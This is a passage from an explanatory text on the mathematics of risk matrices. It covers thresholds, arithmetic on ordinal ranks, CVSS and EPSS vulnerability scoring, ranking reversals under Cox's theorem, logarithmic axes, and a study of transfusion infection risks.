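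The company can often calculate the probability above which a single fix is worth buying. Suppose the fix costs C and would remove a fraction r of a loss L that has probability p. If the company cares only about expected loss, the fix is worth buying when p × r × L is greater than C, so the threshold for p is C/(rL). For a $60,000 fix that would remove three-quarters of a $500,000 loss, the threshold is 60,000 ÷ 375,000, or 16%. If the loss were $2 million, the threshold would be 4%. The company's fixed boundaries of 10% and 50% match neither threshold, and no single fixed boundary could match both.

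Mistakes near a derived threshold also cost little. At 16%, the fix saves exactly its cost on average. If the true probability is 17% and the company wrongly decides against the fix, it gives up an average of $3,750. A mistake at the edge of a category can cost much more. The problem with a 49% chance of losing $500,000 is yellow, so a company that spends money only on red risks won't buy the fix. It gives up $123,750 on average, because the $60,000 fix would have saved an average of $183,750.

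The derived threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the team puts the probability anywhere between 5% and 30%, a threshold of 16% doesn't determine the decision, but the team can see that it needs to study whether the probability is above or below 16%.

Boundaries chosen for convenience are still useful when many people need to coordinate. A supplier bidding to build an ASIL C part needs to know which requirements apply, and a shared boundary makes that clear even if nobody can derive its exact position. The same argument applies to classes of attacker that a security standard separates by budget. Arbitrary boundaries cause problems for cases close to them, so a rater with such a case should pass on the estimate along with the class.

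## Adding and multiplying ranks

After sorting risks into categories, teams often calculate with the category numbers. The drilling example multiplied a likelihood score by a severity score, and ISO 26262 adds three class numbers. Failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a product, multiplies three ranks from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Krisper remarks that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" find it plausible to multiply the numbers that replace them.

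### The relabelling argument

The case against this arithmetic has three premises:

1. A ranked category records only an order, so any rising series of numbers describes the same judgements equally well.
2. A conclusion that follows from the judgements alone must come out the same with every such series.
3. Comparisons between products of ranks, or between sums of ranks, can come out differently.

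So these comparisons don't follow from the judgements alone, because they also depend on the numbers that someone chose as labels. To see this, take risk A, in the second category for likelihood and the fifth for severity, and risk B, in the third category for both:

| Labels for the five categories | Risk A | Risk B | Larger product | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10; 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 × 3 = 9; 3 + 3 = 6 | A | A |
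| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 × 6 = 12; 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16; 4 + 4 = 8 | B | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 2 × 7 = 14; 2 + 7 = 9 | 5 × 5 = 25; 5 + 5 = 10 | B | B |

Nobody has changed their mind about either risk between the rows.

Many comparisons stay the same when the ranks are relabelled. If one risk is higher on one axis and at least as high on the other, it has the larger product and the larger sum under any positive labels. Relabelling can change the order only when one risk is more likely and the other is more severe. If ratings fell evenly and independently over a five-by-five grid, 32% of pairs would meet this condition. The share is higher where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A team also most wants a score for these pairs, since it can rank the others by looking at them.

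A defender can also reject the first premise. An assessor who picks 4 over 3 may have a definite step size in mind, in which case the score records more than rank order. That is a fair reply, but the scale's designer must then say how big the steps are.

### Scales that run downward

Some organisations give the worst category a 1, so the lowest product marks the largest risk. This can also change the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, two risks rated (1, 5) and (3, 3) have products of 5 and 9, so the second risk ranks first. If 1 is worst instead, the same risks are rated (5, 1) and (3, 3). The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower product now marks the larger risk, so the first risk ranks first.

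Adding scores gives the same ranking whether the 1-to-5 scale runs upward, with 5 as the highest risk, or downward, with 1 as the highest. Each downward score is 6 minus the upward score, so the downward sum is 12 minus the upward sum. Multiplying can change the ranking. For upward scores a and b, the downward product is (6 − a)(6 − b) = 36 − 6(a + b) + ab. If two risks have the same sum but different products, reversing the scale always swaps their order. The risk whose two scores are closer together ranks higher on the upward scale and lower on the downward one.

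Of the 30 oil-industry papers that Thomas and colleagues surveyed, five used descending scores and the rest used ascending ones, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. With ascending scores, their drilling risks scored 20 for the fluid loss, 15 for the well-control problem and 12 for the blowout. On a descending six-point scale, where the lowest product ranks first, the same risks score 2 × 3 = 6, 4 × 2 = 8 and 5 × 1 = 5. The blowout moves from last place to first, which happens to match its rank by expected loss.

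### The US Army's weighted grid

The Army grid that Wall reproduces contains weighted sums, but Wall's formula for the grid multiplies the two weighted scores. For an "almost certain" and "serious" event, the formula gives (0.4 × 5) × (0.6 × 3) = 3.6 instead of the grid's 3.8.

In a product, the weights can't affect the ranking because they multiply every cell by the same 0.24, but in a sum they make one step of severity worth one and a half steps of likelihood. The two rules also rank some risks differently. A "likely" and "marginal" event has a value of 2.4 in the grid, below the 2.8 of a "catastrophic" event that "almost never" happens. Multiplying would put the likely event ahead, because 3 × 2 is more than 1 × 4.

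The severity scores weight a catastrophic outcome only a third more than a serious one. Wall points out that a decision-maker may consider a catastrophic outcome five times as important as a serious one. "Catastrophic" would then need a score of 15 instead of 4. This would raise the cell for a catastrophe that almost never happens from 2.8, which is yellow, to 9.4. The red cell for "almost certain" and "serious" is far lower, at 3.8.

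According to Wall, a product of scores is meaningless unless the likelihood score equals the probability and the severity score equals the decision-maker's payoff. This condition is slightly too strict, because scores proportional to these quantities are enough to rank risks. But ranks are seldom proportional to them. For likelihood scores of 1 to 5 to be proportional, they would have to stand for probabilities such as 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

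### Scores as logarithms

There is a better defence of adding. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

If every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the scores are logarithmic and their sum rises and falls with expected loss. Suppose likelihood scores of 1 to 5 stand for chances of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and severity scores of 1 to 5 stand for losses of $1,000, $10,000 and so on up to $10 million. The ratings (1, 5) and (3, 3) then both have an expected loss of $1,000. Adding the scores correctly gives 6 for both, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9, which wrongly ranks the second risk higher.

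On such a scale the relabelling argument fails at its first premise, because the scores record ratios as well as an order. But the scale has to meet several conditions:

- Each step on an axis must multiply the quantity by the same factor. In the sample scale that JPT describes, one likelihood category runs from 1% to 5%, a factor of five, and another from 10% to 20%, a factor of two.
- The factor must be the same on both axes, or the weights must correct for the difference. If likelihood rises fivefold per step and severity tenfold, a severity step should count for log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.43 likelihood steps.
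- No category can be open-ended, because the score then has no definite amount to stand for.

The Army weights severity 1.5 times as heavily as probability, which would be nearly right if each step multiplied probability by five and loss by ten. If the steps were equal on both axes, the same weights would raise losses to the power of 1.5, which suits a decision-maker who fears ruin. Either interpretation would make the grid defensible, but its categories are defined only in words, so nobody can check whether either one applies.

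Krisper describes the three ratings in ISO 26262 as logarithmic ranks, and the standard adds them, which is the right operation for such ranks. But the steps between ranks look uneven, at least when engineers measure exposure by frequency. Going from "a few times a year" to once a month adds one to the total and multiplies exposure by perhaps four. Going from once a month to almost every trip also adds one, but it multiplies exposure by about 60 for someone who drives twice a day, or about 730 trips a year.

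Even a perfect logarithmic scale groups different values into the same category. With tenfold bands on both axes, a risk whose total is one point higher than another's can therefore have an expected loss up to ten times smaller. If its total is two points higher, its expected loss is always larger.

### How CVSS turns categories into a score

The main security case is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports security response teams, maintains it. In version 3, which dates from 2015, an analyst chooses a category for each of eight properties of a flaw, and a table turns the categories into decimals. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, reproduce the table:

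| Property | Decimals |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network 0.85; local network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; physically present 0.2 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| Action needed from a user | None 0.85; some 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (one rating each) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

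The eighth property, scope, records whether the attack can reach beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component. If it can't, the score has two parts:

Exploitability = 8.22 × the product of the first four decimals

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the three loss decimals. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with the worst rating for every property gets 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

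The relabelling test applies to the decimals. If the same flaw is exploitable only from the local network, it scores 8.8, which CVSS rates "high". Changing the decimal for "local network" from 0.62 to 0.70 keeps the four positions in the same order but raises the score to 9.1, which is "critical".

The final addition is also hard to interpret. The four exploitability decimals behave like chances of getting past four obstacles. An expected loss would multiply their product by the impact, but CVSS adds the two. Moving all four properties from their worst rating to their mildest divides the exploitability product by 32, yet the score of a flaw with maximum impact falls only from 9.8 to 6.0. Addition would be justified if the two parts were logarithms, but they are not.

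In its history of version 2, CVSS-SIG, the FIRST group that develops CVSS, lists "multiplicative equations issues" among the faults of the first formula, along with scores that clustered around a few values. Jonathan Spring and colleagues later objected that the version 3 formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. Mell and colleagues, including Spring, confirm that the specification doesn't explain the constants, the decimals or a term raised to the 15th power for flaws with a wider scope.

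To develop the CVSS equation, members of CVSS-SIG labelled a set of real flaws by severity in 2014 and 2015, and mathematicians the group hired looked for an equation that would put each flaw in the score range for its label. No equation they found did so exactly, and the specification allows for errors of up to half a point.

Mell and colleagues then tested the results. Twelve experts from CVSS-SIG compared pairs drawn from 66 combinations of ratings, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The experts judged whether the two combinations in each pair were equally severe, or whether one was more severe or much more severe. Mell and colleagues merged the answers by vote and looked for the set of scores that fitted the merged judgements and lay closest to the CVSS scores. Those scores differed from the CVSS scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at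 most.

This answers much of the relabelling argument, which applies to sums and products that nobody has compared with judgements about whole combinations. The designers of CVSS tuned the decimals to fit such judgements, so the equation is in effect a way of filling in a table with 2,592 entries. But the judges were the system's own maintainers, and they compared severity without estimating amounts of damage. Their agreement does not support averaging the scores of fifty flaws or treating an 8 as twice as bad as a 4.

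### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, starts from expert comparisons. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and asked experts which of two sets was more severe. They used the answers to rank the sets with the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players. A gap in Elo points predicts how often an expert would call the higher-ranked set more severe.

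Five members of CVSS-SIG then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical in the ranking, and the group averaged their marks. This step also averaged ranks, and using the median would have avoided that. Finally, the developers fitted the sets into the score ranges version 3 had used for each severity level, and added small adjustments so that every change in a rating moves the score by at least 0.1.

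The broad order no longer depends on decimals that someone assigned to categories, which is an improvement, but the scores still aren't amounts. The developers scaled each severity level separately, so the step from 8.9 to 9.0 may not be the same size as the step from 9.0 to 9.1. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has implemented the version 4.0 severity ratings as decision tables that produce no numerical scores.

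FIRST also stresses that the base score, which most databases publish, measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The base score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and what the affected machine does for its owner. Users can add ratings for both, and FIRST considers the resulting score much closer to risk.

### Whether raters agree

A CVSS score also depends on which categories the analyst picks. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to rate four flaws each under version 3.1. For a Google Chrome flaw, about 70% said the attacker would act over the network and 30% said on the machine itself. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malicious document, about 40% chose the network and 60% the machine. Agreement on Finn's coefficient, where 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for the Chrome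 flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw.

This choice can change the score by a full point. A flaw that needs a user to open a file but is otherwise as bad as possible scores 8.8 if rated "network" and 7.8 if rated "on the machine."

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately picked properties that experts find ambiguous, so their figures probably overstate disagreement about an average flaw. But the types of flaw were common, and a study of CVSS version 2 that used mostly random flaws found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the NVD. Of the 196 participants, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. Both views are reasonable if people use the score to sort flaws roughly and don't rely on the decimal place.

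Who rates a flaw has become more important this year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws entered the public CVE list in 2026. NIST, which runs the NVD, used to score the severity of every flaw itself, but since April it has not routinely done so when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already provided a score (NIST, 2026). The NVD therefore increasingly shows scores from many different raters, including the makers of the flawed software.

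### Exploit probabilities beside CVSS

Many teams now use CVSS alongside the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Unlike CVSS scores, these probabilities are on a ratio scale if the forecasts are accurate. Version 5 appeared on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

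Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared EPSS version 4 with CVSS version 3 for a team that can examine only 5% of new flaws. They ranked the flaws by their scores 30 days after publication, then checked which ones entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Places on each list | Later entered the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
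|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Range compression explains part of the CVSS result. So many flaws score exactly 9.8 that the tie-breaker, publication date, determined 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the 2025 list. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine of the 40, so EPSS clearly did better that year. The early 2026 result is inconclusive, because CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five flaws depending on how the ties were broken. Neither list included 21 of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group.

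EPSS scores can also come too late. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined flaws in the same government catalogue and found that 22.4% had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that every eligible flaw in their sample had a score after 30 days, but they had already excluded flaws that entered the catalogue before then.

EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world. A company still has to estimate its own chance of being a victim and what the attack would cost to calculate its expected loss. Multiplying EPSS by the CVSS score doesn't give that figure. A flaw with a 4% EPSS probability and a CVSS score of 9.8 gets 0.392, and one with 7% and 5.5 gets 0.385. These flaws are almost equal risks only if a 9.8 does about 1.8 times as much harm as a 5.5. If it does ten times as much harm, the first flaw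 is nearly six times the risk of the second.

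## Ranking reversals and Cox's theorem

One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. But the US military's Standard 882C gives the ten-pound leak the higher rating. Krisper, who retells this example from Cox, explains that both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency category, "frequent". A frequent event of negligible severity, such as the one-ounce leak, is rated medium. The ten-pound leak's severity is marginal or even critical, and a frequent event of either severity is rated high.

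This is a ranking reversal, in which the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating. Range compression causes it here. The ten-pound leak is 160 times as large, which raises its severity rating by at least one step. The one-ounce leak happens 840 times as often, but both leaks count as frequent, so they get the same frequency rating. A security team could make the same mistake by rating a single theft of 10,000 customer records above a website fault that exposes one record every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year.

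Matrices can also underrate the rarer event. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre every week with an aircraft that leaks 100 litres every half-year. The car loses 26 litres a year and the aircraft 200. On Krisper's four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency. The aircraft scores 4 for impact, and 1 for frequency if the assessor treats twice a year as "yearly". Multiplying the scores gives the car 6 and the aircraft 4, so the car ranks higher even though it leaks less per year.

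### Equal-risk curves

An equal-risk curve joins all pairs of probability and severity that have the same expected loss. The curve for $50,000, for example, passes through a 5% chance of losing $1 million, a 10% chance of losing $500,000 and a 50% chance of losing $100,000. With probability on the horizontal axis and severity on the vertical, the curve slopes down to the right, because a more likely event must cost less to have the same expected loss. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

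For this reason, every matrix with more than one colour allows some reversals. Such a matrix has two cells of different colours that share an edge, and an equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge runs through both cells. Risks above the curve in the lower-rated cell are larger than risks below it in the higher-rated cell.

Pickering (2010), in *Risk Matrices*, gives an example from a five-by-five grid used in workplace safety, with both axes running from 0 to 1. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a consequence of 0.5 is rated medium, and one with 0.05 and 0.65 is rated high. Their expected losses are 0.05 and about 0.03, so a manager who follows the ratings will deal with the smaller risk first. Moving the grid lines or adding rows doesn't eliminate these reversals. The designer can only choose which colours they affect and limit their size.

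### A case in which every comparison is wrong

Cox also proved that a matrix can be "worse than useless". The proof needs only the two-by-two grid from the discussion of range compression, with each axis divided at 0.5 and the green, yellow and red cells rated low, medium and high. That grid did fairly well with evenly spread hazards. Now suppose instead that frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, and that they all lie on a falling line, frequency = 0.75 − severity:

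| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

The same pattern holds along the whole line, where every medium risk is smaller than every low one. A hazard with severity s has an expected loss of s(0.75 − s), which rises until s reaches 0.375 and then falls. The rating is low when severity and frequency are both below 0.5, which means s is between 0.25 and 0.5. The expected loss is 0.125 at both ends of that interval, so it is higher than 0.125 for every low hazard and at most 0.125 for the rest. The rest are all medium, because a high rating requires severity and frequency to both reach 0.5, and they add up to only 0.75.

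If the severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, a third of the hazards are rated low and two-thirds medium. Two hazards picked at random get different ratings 4/9 of the time, and when they do, the smaller risk always gets the higher rating. A manager who follows the ratings and tosses a coin for ties picks the larger risk in 28% of pairs, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

A negative correlation alone doesn't produce this result. If the line is frequency = 1.25 − severity, the correlation is just as strong, but the hazards in the middle of the line have values of at least 0.5 on both axes, so the matrix rates them high. Their expected losses are at least 0.375, and every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss, so the matrix correctly orders every pair with different ratings. The middle hazards are the largest risks on both lines, but the matrix rates them low on the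 earlier line and high on this one. In general, the matrix orders all pairs with different ratings incorrectly if frequency and severity add up to a constant between 0.5 and 1, and correctly if the constant is between 1 and 1.5.

A team that finds a negative correlation in its risk register should therefore check the sizes of the risks before distrusting the ratings. Krisper warns that ordinal categories are too coarse to show how two factors vary together. A team can calculate a rank correlation from categories alone, but can't tell from it which of the two lines its risks resemble.

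### Why severe events tend to be rare

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect negative correlation in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the hazards with the most serious consequences rarer. In security, a company creates this pattern when it protects its payroll system better than its canteen menu screen.

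The way people compile a risk list can add to the effect. Suppose a company has equally many problems in each cell of a three-by-three grid, so that likelihood and severity are unrelated. It fixes the problems that are high on both axes and leaves those that are low on both off the list. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation among the remaining problems is −0.5, even though no individual risk has changed.

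Attackers' costs probably also make severe attacks less common. Sending a million fraudulent emails costs very little, so these attacks are common, whereas shutting down a whole company usually takes more skill and time. But automation can make severe attacks cheaper too, so a team shouldn't assume the correlation found in an old list still holds.

### Three conditions on the colours

Because no colouring prevents every reversal, Cox asked which ones a matrix must at least avoid. Eight to Late sets out the three conditions:

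- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows in both probability and severity can't pass straight from a green cell into a red one. It must cross a cell of another colour first.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks should get equal colours. Rectangular cells make this impossible, so Cox requires it only for red and green. Unless it lies between a red and a green cell, a cell whose risks overlap in size with those in red cells but not with those in green ones must be red, and in the opposite case it must be green. A cell that overlaps with both gets an intermediate colour.

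The small company's matrix fails the first condition. A 55% chance of losing $110,000 to fake invoices is high likelihood and medium severity, so it is red. A 9% chance of losing $900,000 through stolen designs is low likelihood and medium severity, so it is green. The expected losses are $60,500 and $81,000 respectively, so the company must act on the smaller risk but may accept the larger one.

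Its category boundaries cause this error. A green risk can have an expected loss of almost $100,000, while a red one can have as little as 50% × $100,000 = $50,000. These two amounts would be equal if the likelihood boundaries differed by the same factor as the severity boundaries, but the likelihood boundaries (10% and 50%) differ by a factor of five and the severity boundaries ($100,000 and $1 million) by a factor of ten. If the company lowers its $1 million boundary to $500,000, every green risk will have an expected loss below $50,000 and every red one at least $50,000.

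The matrix would still fail betweenness. A 9.9% chance of losing $495,000 would be green and a 10% chance of losing $500,000 would be red, because a green cell and a red cell meet at a corner.

### Where red cells cannot go

Two proofs narrow down the possible colourings. The first shows that under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose they share a vertical edge at probability P, with green on the left and red on the right. Choose two severities along that edge, a smaller one a and a larger one b. Take a green risk just left of the edge with severity b, and a red risk just right of it with severity a. If each lies a distance ε from the edge, their expected losses are:

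Green: (P − ε) × b

Red: (P + ε) × a

The green risk is larger whenever ε is less than P(b − a)/(a + b), and such an ε always exists because b is larger than a. For example, with P at 50%, a green risk of 49% × 0.74 = 0.36 exceeds a red one of 51% × 0.51 = 0.26. The same argument applies to a horizontal edge, with probability and severity exchanged. Graphically, an equal-risk curve passes through both cells, with some green risks above it and some red ones below.

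A weakly consistent matrix with both red and green cells therefore needs at least three colours, because with only two, some red cell would share an edge with a green one.

The second proof shows that no cell in the left column (the lowest likelihoods) or the bottom row (the lowest severities) can be red. It assumes that both axes start at zero and that the bottom-left cell is green. A risk in that cell might have a probability of 0.2 and a severity of 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.04. Every cell in the left column includes probabilities close to zero, so each contains risks with a smaller expected loss than that. For example, the top-left cell contains a risk with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.9, for an expected loss of 0.009. If that cell were red, a red risk would be smaller than a green one. The same argument applies to the bottom row with the axes exchanged.

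A decision-maker who cares about more than expected loss can't avoid these results by choosing another payoff function. The first proof works for any measure of risk that rises smoothly with both probability and severity, and the second also requires the measure to fall to zero when either of them does. Wall's preferred payoff function, multiplied by the probability, meets both requirements. A reader of Eight to Late raised a different objection, that probability and impact are distributions rather than single numbers. The blog's author agreed, but replied that the rules apply to teams that use the simple formula anyway.

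### The colouring that the theorem allows

Under Cox's theorem, a matrix that meets all three conditions has only green cells in the left column and bottom row, and no red cells in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom.

The cells along the left and bottom edges can't be red, by the second proof, and betweenness rules out an intermediate colour for them. A red cell in the second column or row would then share an edge with a green one, which the first proof forbids. For a three-colour grid of three by three or four by four, with equal categories, only one colouring remains. In the smaller grid the top-right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. The larger one looks like this:

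| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.25 | Likelihood 0.25–0.5 | Likelihood 0.5–0.75 | Likelihood 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75–1** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **0.5–0.75** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **0.25–0.5** | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| **0–0.25** | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Every green risk here is below 0.25, and every red one is at least 0.25. The yellow cell in the top row contains risks from about 0.19 to 0.5, so it overlaps with both colors.

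According to Krisper, a five-by-five grid allows two colourings, one of which has 17 green cells and 3 red ones. Pickering puts the chance that such a grid correctly ranks two random hazards at 3/25 × 17/25, or 8.2%, but that covers only pairs in which the red hazard is drawn first. Including pairs in which the green hazard is drawn first raises the chance to 16.3%, so the grid still cannot rank about five in six pairs with certainty.

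Real matrices seldom follow these rules. JPT reports that most of the oil-industry papers Thomas and colleagues examined assigned colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Standard 882C has no high cell next to a low one, but it rates a catastrophic event high even when its likelihood is "remote", the second-lowest category. The theorem doesn't allow that when the axes start at zero. Even a matrix that met all three conditions could get a pair like the fuel leaks wrong, because the conditions protect comparisons between the top and bottom colours but let yellow overlap with both.

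The permitted colouring also makes a 33% chance of the worst possible loss green on the three-by-three grid. Under Cox's conditions, green means only "smaller than every red risk", but many companies read it as "acceptable". Pickering sees a benefit in keeping the least likely events green, because many matrices prescribe action against a meteorite strike, however improbable, on the grounds that it would be catastrophic. But a category that runs from zero to 33% groups the meteorite strike with risks that no sensible board would ignore.

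The most debatable condition is betweenness. With equal categories on both axes, the company's original colours satisfy weak consistency and consistent colouring, and fail only betweenness, because red and green cells touch at corners. The claim that only one colouring is logical therefore depends on accepting betweenness. The condition makes sense if estimates are rough, because a small revision shouldn't turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. It makes less sense if the company has a definite limit on expected loss, because a risk just over the limit should then lead to a different decision from one just under it.

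### What changes on logarithmic axes

Drawing an axis on a logarithmic scale doesn't change any rating if the boundaries keep their values, because each risk stays in the same cell. The lower limit of the scale matters more, because a logarithmic axis can't reach zero. A fully specified scale therefore has to start at some positive value, and the second proof then fails.

Take a grid with four tenfold likelihood categories, from 0.01% to 100%, and four tenfold severity categories, from $1,000 to $10 million. The largest risk in the bottom-left cell is 0.1% × $10,000 = $10, and the smallest risk in the bottom-right cell is 10% × $1,000 = $100, so weak consistency no longer prevents the bottom-right cell from being red. A safety matrix may need a red cell there. If its severity scale starts at one death, a 50% yearly chance of one death falls in the lowest severity category, but most organisations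 would still want it to be red.

| Result | Axes that start at zero | Tenfold categories with positive lower limits |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring cells of different colours allow reversals | Holds | Holds, but by less than a factor of ten |
| Red can't share an edge with green | Holds | Holds |
| Red and green need a third colour | Holds | Holds |
| No red in the left column or bottom row | Holds | Fails |
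| A single colouring for equal three-by-three and four-by-four grids | Holds | Fails |

A colouring that works for one set of axes can fail for another. Copying Cox's four-by-four colours onto this grid would even break weak consistency. A 0.09% chance of losing $9 million would be green and a 1.1% chance of losing $110,000 would be red, although their expected losses are $8,100 and $1,210 respectively.

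Colours on the logarithmic grid should follow its falling diagonals because, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes, lines of equal risk run diagonally across such a matrix. The ministry's guidance reproduces an International Maritime Organization matrix that works this way, adding a frequency index from 1 to 7 to a severity index from 1 to 4. When each category covers a tenfold range, one yellow diagonal between green and red is enough for weak consistency, and two are enough for betweenness as well.

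Two risks can still be ranked in the wrong order if their expected losses differ by less than a factor of ten, as can happen when a team adds logarithmic scores. A 9% chance of losing $90,000 has an expected loss of $8,100, while an 11% chance of losing $11,000 has an expected loss of $1,210. The second risk is one likelihood category higher, so it gets the higher rating if a colour boundary lies between their diagonals. A list could consist entirely of such pairs, with the lower-rated risks near the tops of their cells and the higher-rated ones near the bottoms. On Cox's falling line the errors have no such limit, because a medium risk can be arbitrarily close to zero.

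In *Improving risk matrices*, E. S. Levine argues that logarithmic matrices distinguish better between hazards whose risks span a wide range, and examines how well they satisfy earlier design rules. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Levine still considers matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when frequency and consequence are negatively correlated. The improvement also depends on keeping the lower limits. A category such as "under 0.2%" includes probabilities close to zero, however the designer draws the axis, so the second proof applies again. A severity category with no upper limit can also cause a large risk to be rated too low. If the company adopted Cox's three-by-three colours with its original boundaries, a 9% chance of losing $50 million would be green, although its expected loss of $4.5 million is nine times that of the smallest red risk.

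### Fitting the colours to a limit

Later design advice starts from how much risk an organisation will tolerate. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, recommends logarithmic axes and notes that many companies calibrate their matrices against risk tolerance criteria. It counts ranking reversals among the most significant flaws of matrices. It advises designers to understand the risk model behind the matrix and to map likelihood and severity levels to ratings carefully.

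The small company can do this with one equal-risk curve. Suppose it will tolerate an expected loss of up to $50,000 from any one risk, and has lowered its upper severity boundary to $500,000. A cell should be green if all its risks are below the curve, red if none is, and yellow if the curve passes through it:

| | Low likelihood (under 10%) | Medium likelihood (10% to 50%) | High likelihood (50% or more) |
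|---|---|---|---|
| **High severity ($500,000 or more)** | Yellow: from near zero, with no upper limit | Red: $50,000 or more | Red: $250,000 or more |
| **Medium severity ($100,000 to $500,000)** | Green: under $50,000 | Yellow: $10,000 to $250,000 | Red: $50,000 or more |
| **Low severity (under $100,000)** | Green: under $10,000 | Green: under $50,000 | Yellow: up to $100,000 |

These are the company's original colours, but each one now has a definite meaning. Green risks are within the limit, red ones have reached or passed it, and yellow ones could be either, so the team has to calculate their expected loss. It can't conclude that a yellow risk is smaller than a red one. The top-left cell needs the most care because it contains the rare disasters.

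Vatanpour and colleagues describe a related approach from Alberta, where guidance for drinking-water safety plans assigns numbers to frequency and consequence and uses their product to place each risk in the matrix. They think this probably avoids worse-than-random results if the assigned numbers are valid. Ranks from 1 to 5 would usually not be valid, as the relabelling argument showed.

### Testing the charge on blood transfusions

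Vatanpour and colleagues also looked for reversals in real data. They chose infections that patients can catch from donated blood, because health authorities had made a concerted effort to estimate how often each one occurs. They listed 12 infections in Canada from 1987 to 1996. Eleven of the frequencies come from blood donors, but for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, they had to use the rate in the whole population.

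The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million to 0.9, so the matrix used logarithmic categories, six for frequency and five for severity. Each cell had one of four colours. The researchers judged each infection's severity using criteria from the UK's National Health Service and gave it a value from 10 to 100,000. They then multiplied frequency by severity and compared the products with the colours.

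The matrix produced no reversals among the 12 infections, even though frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, the kind of pattern Cox warned about. Epstein-Barr virus, with a frequency of 0.9 and a severity of 100, was yellow and had a product of 90. Cytomegalovirus, in the same cell, had a product of 40. The other ten infections were green, and none had a product above 3. The colours therefore ordered 20 of the 66 pairs, all correctly, and left 46 tied. The matrix also compressed risks severely, giving the same green to products from 0.003 to 3, a factor of about 1,000.

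The researchers found reversals only after they added invented hazards. No real infection had a frequency in the middle of the range, so they fitted a curve to the data and generated four points to fill the gap. Two of these fell in yellow cells, with products of 0.21 and 0.5. TT virus, a common infection with an assigned severity of only 10, was in a green cell even though its product was higher, at 3, or 10 on the fitted curve.

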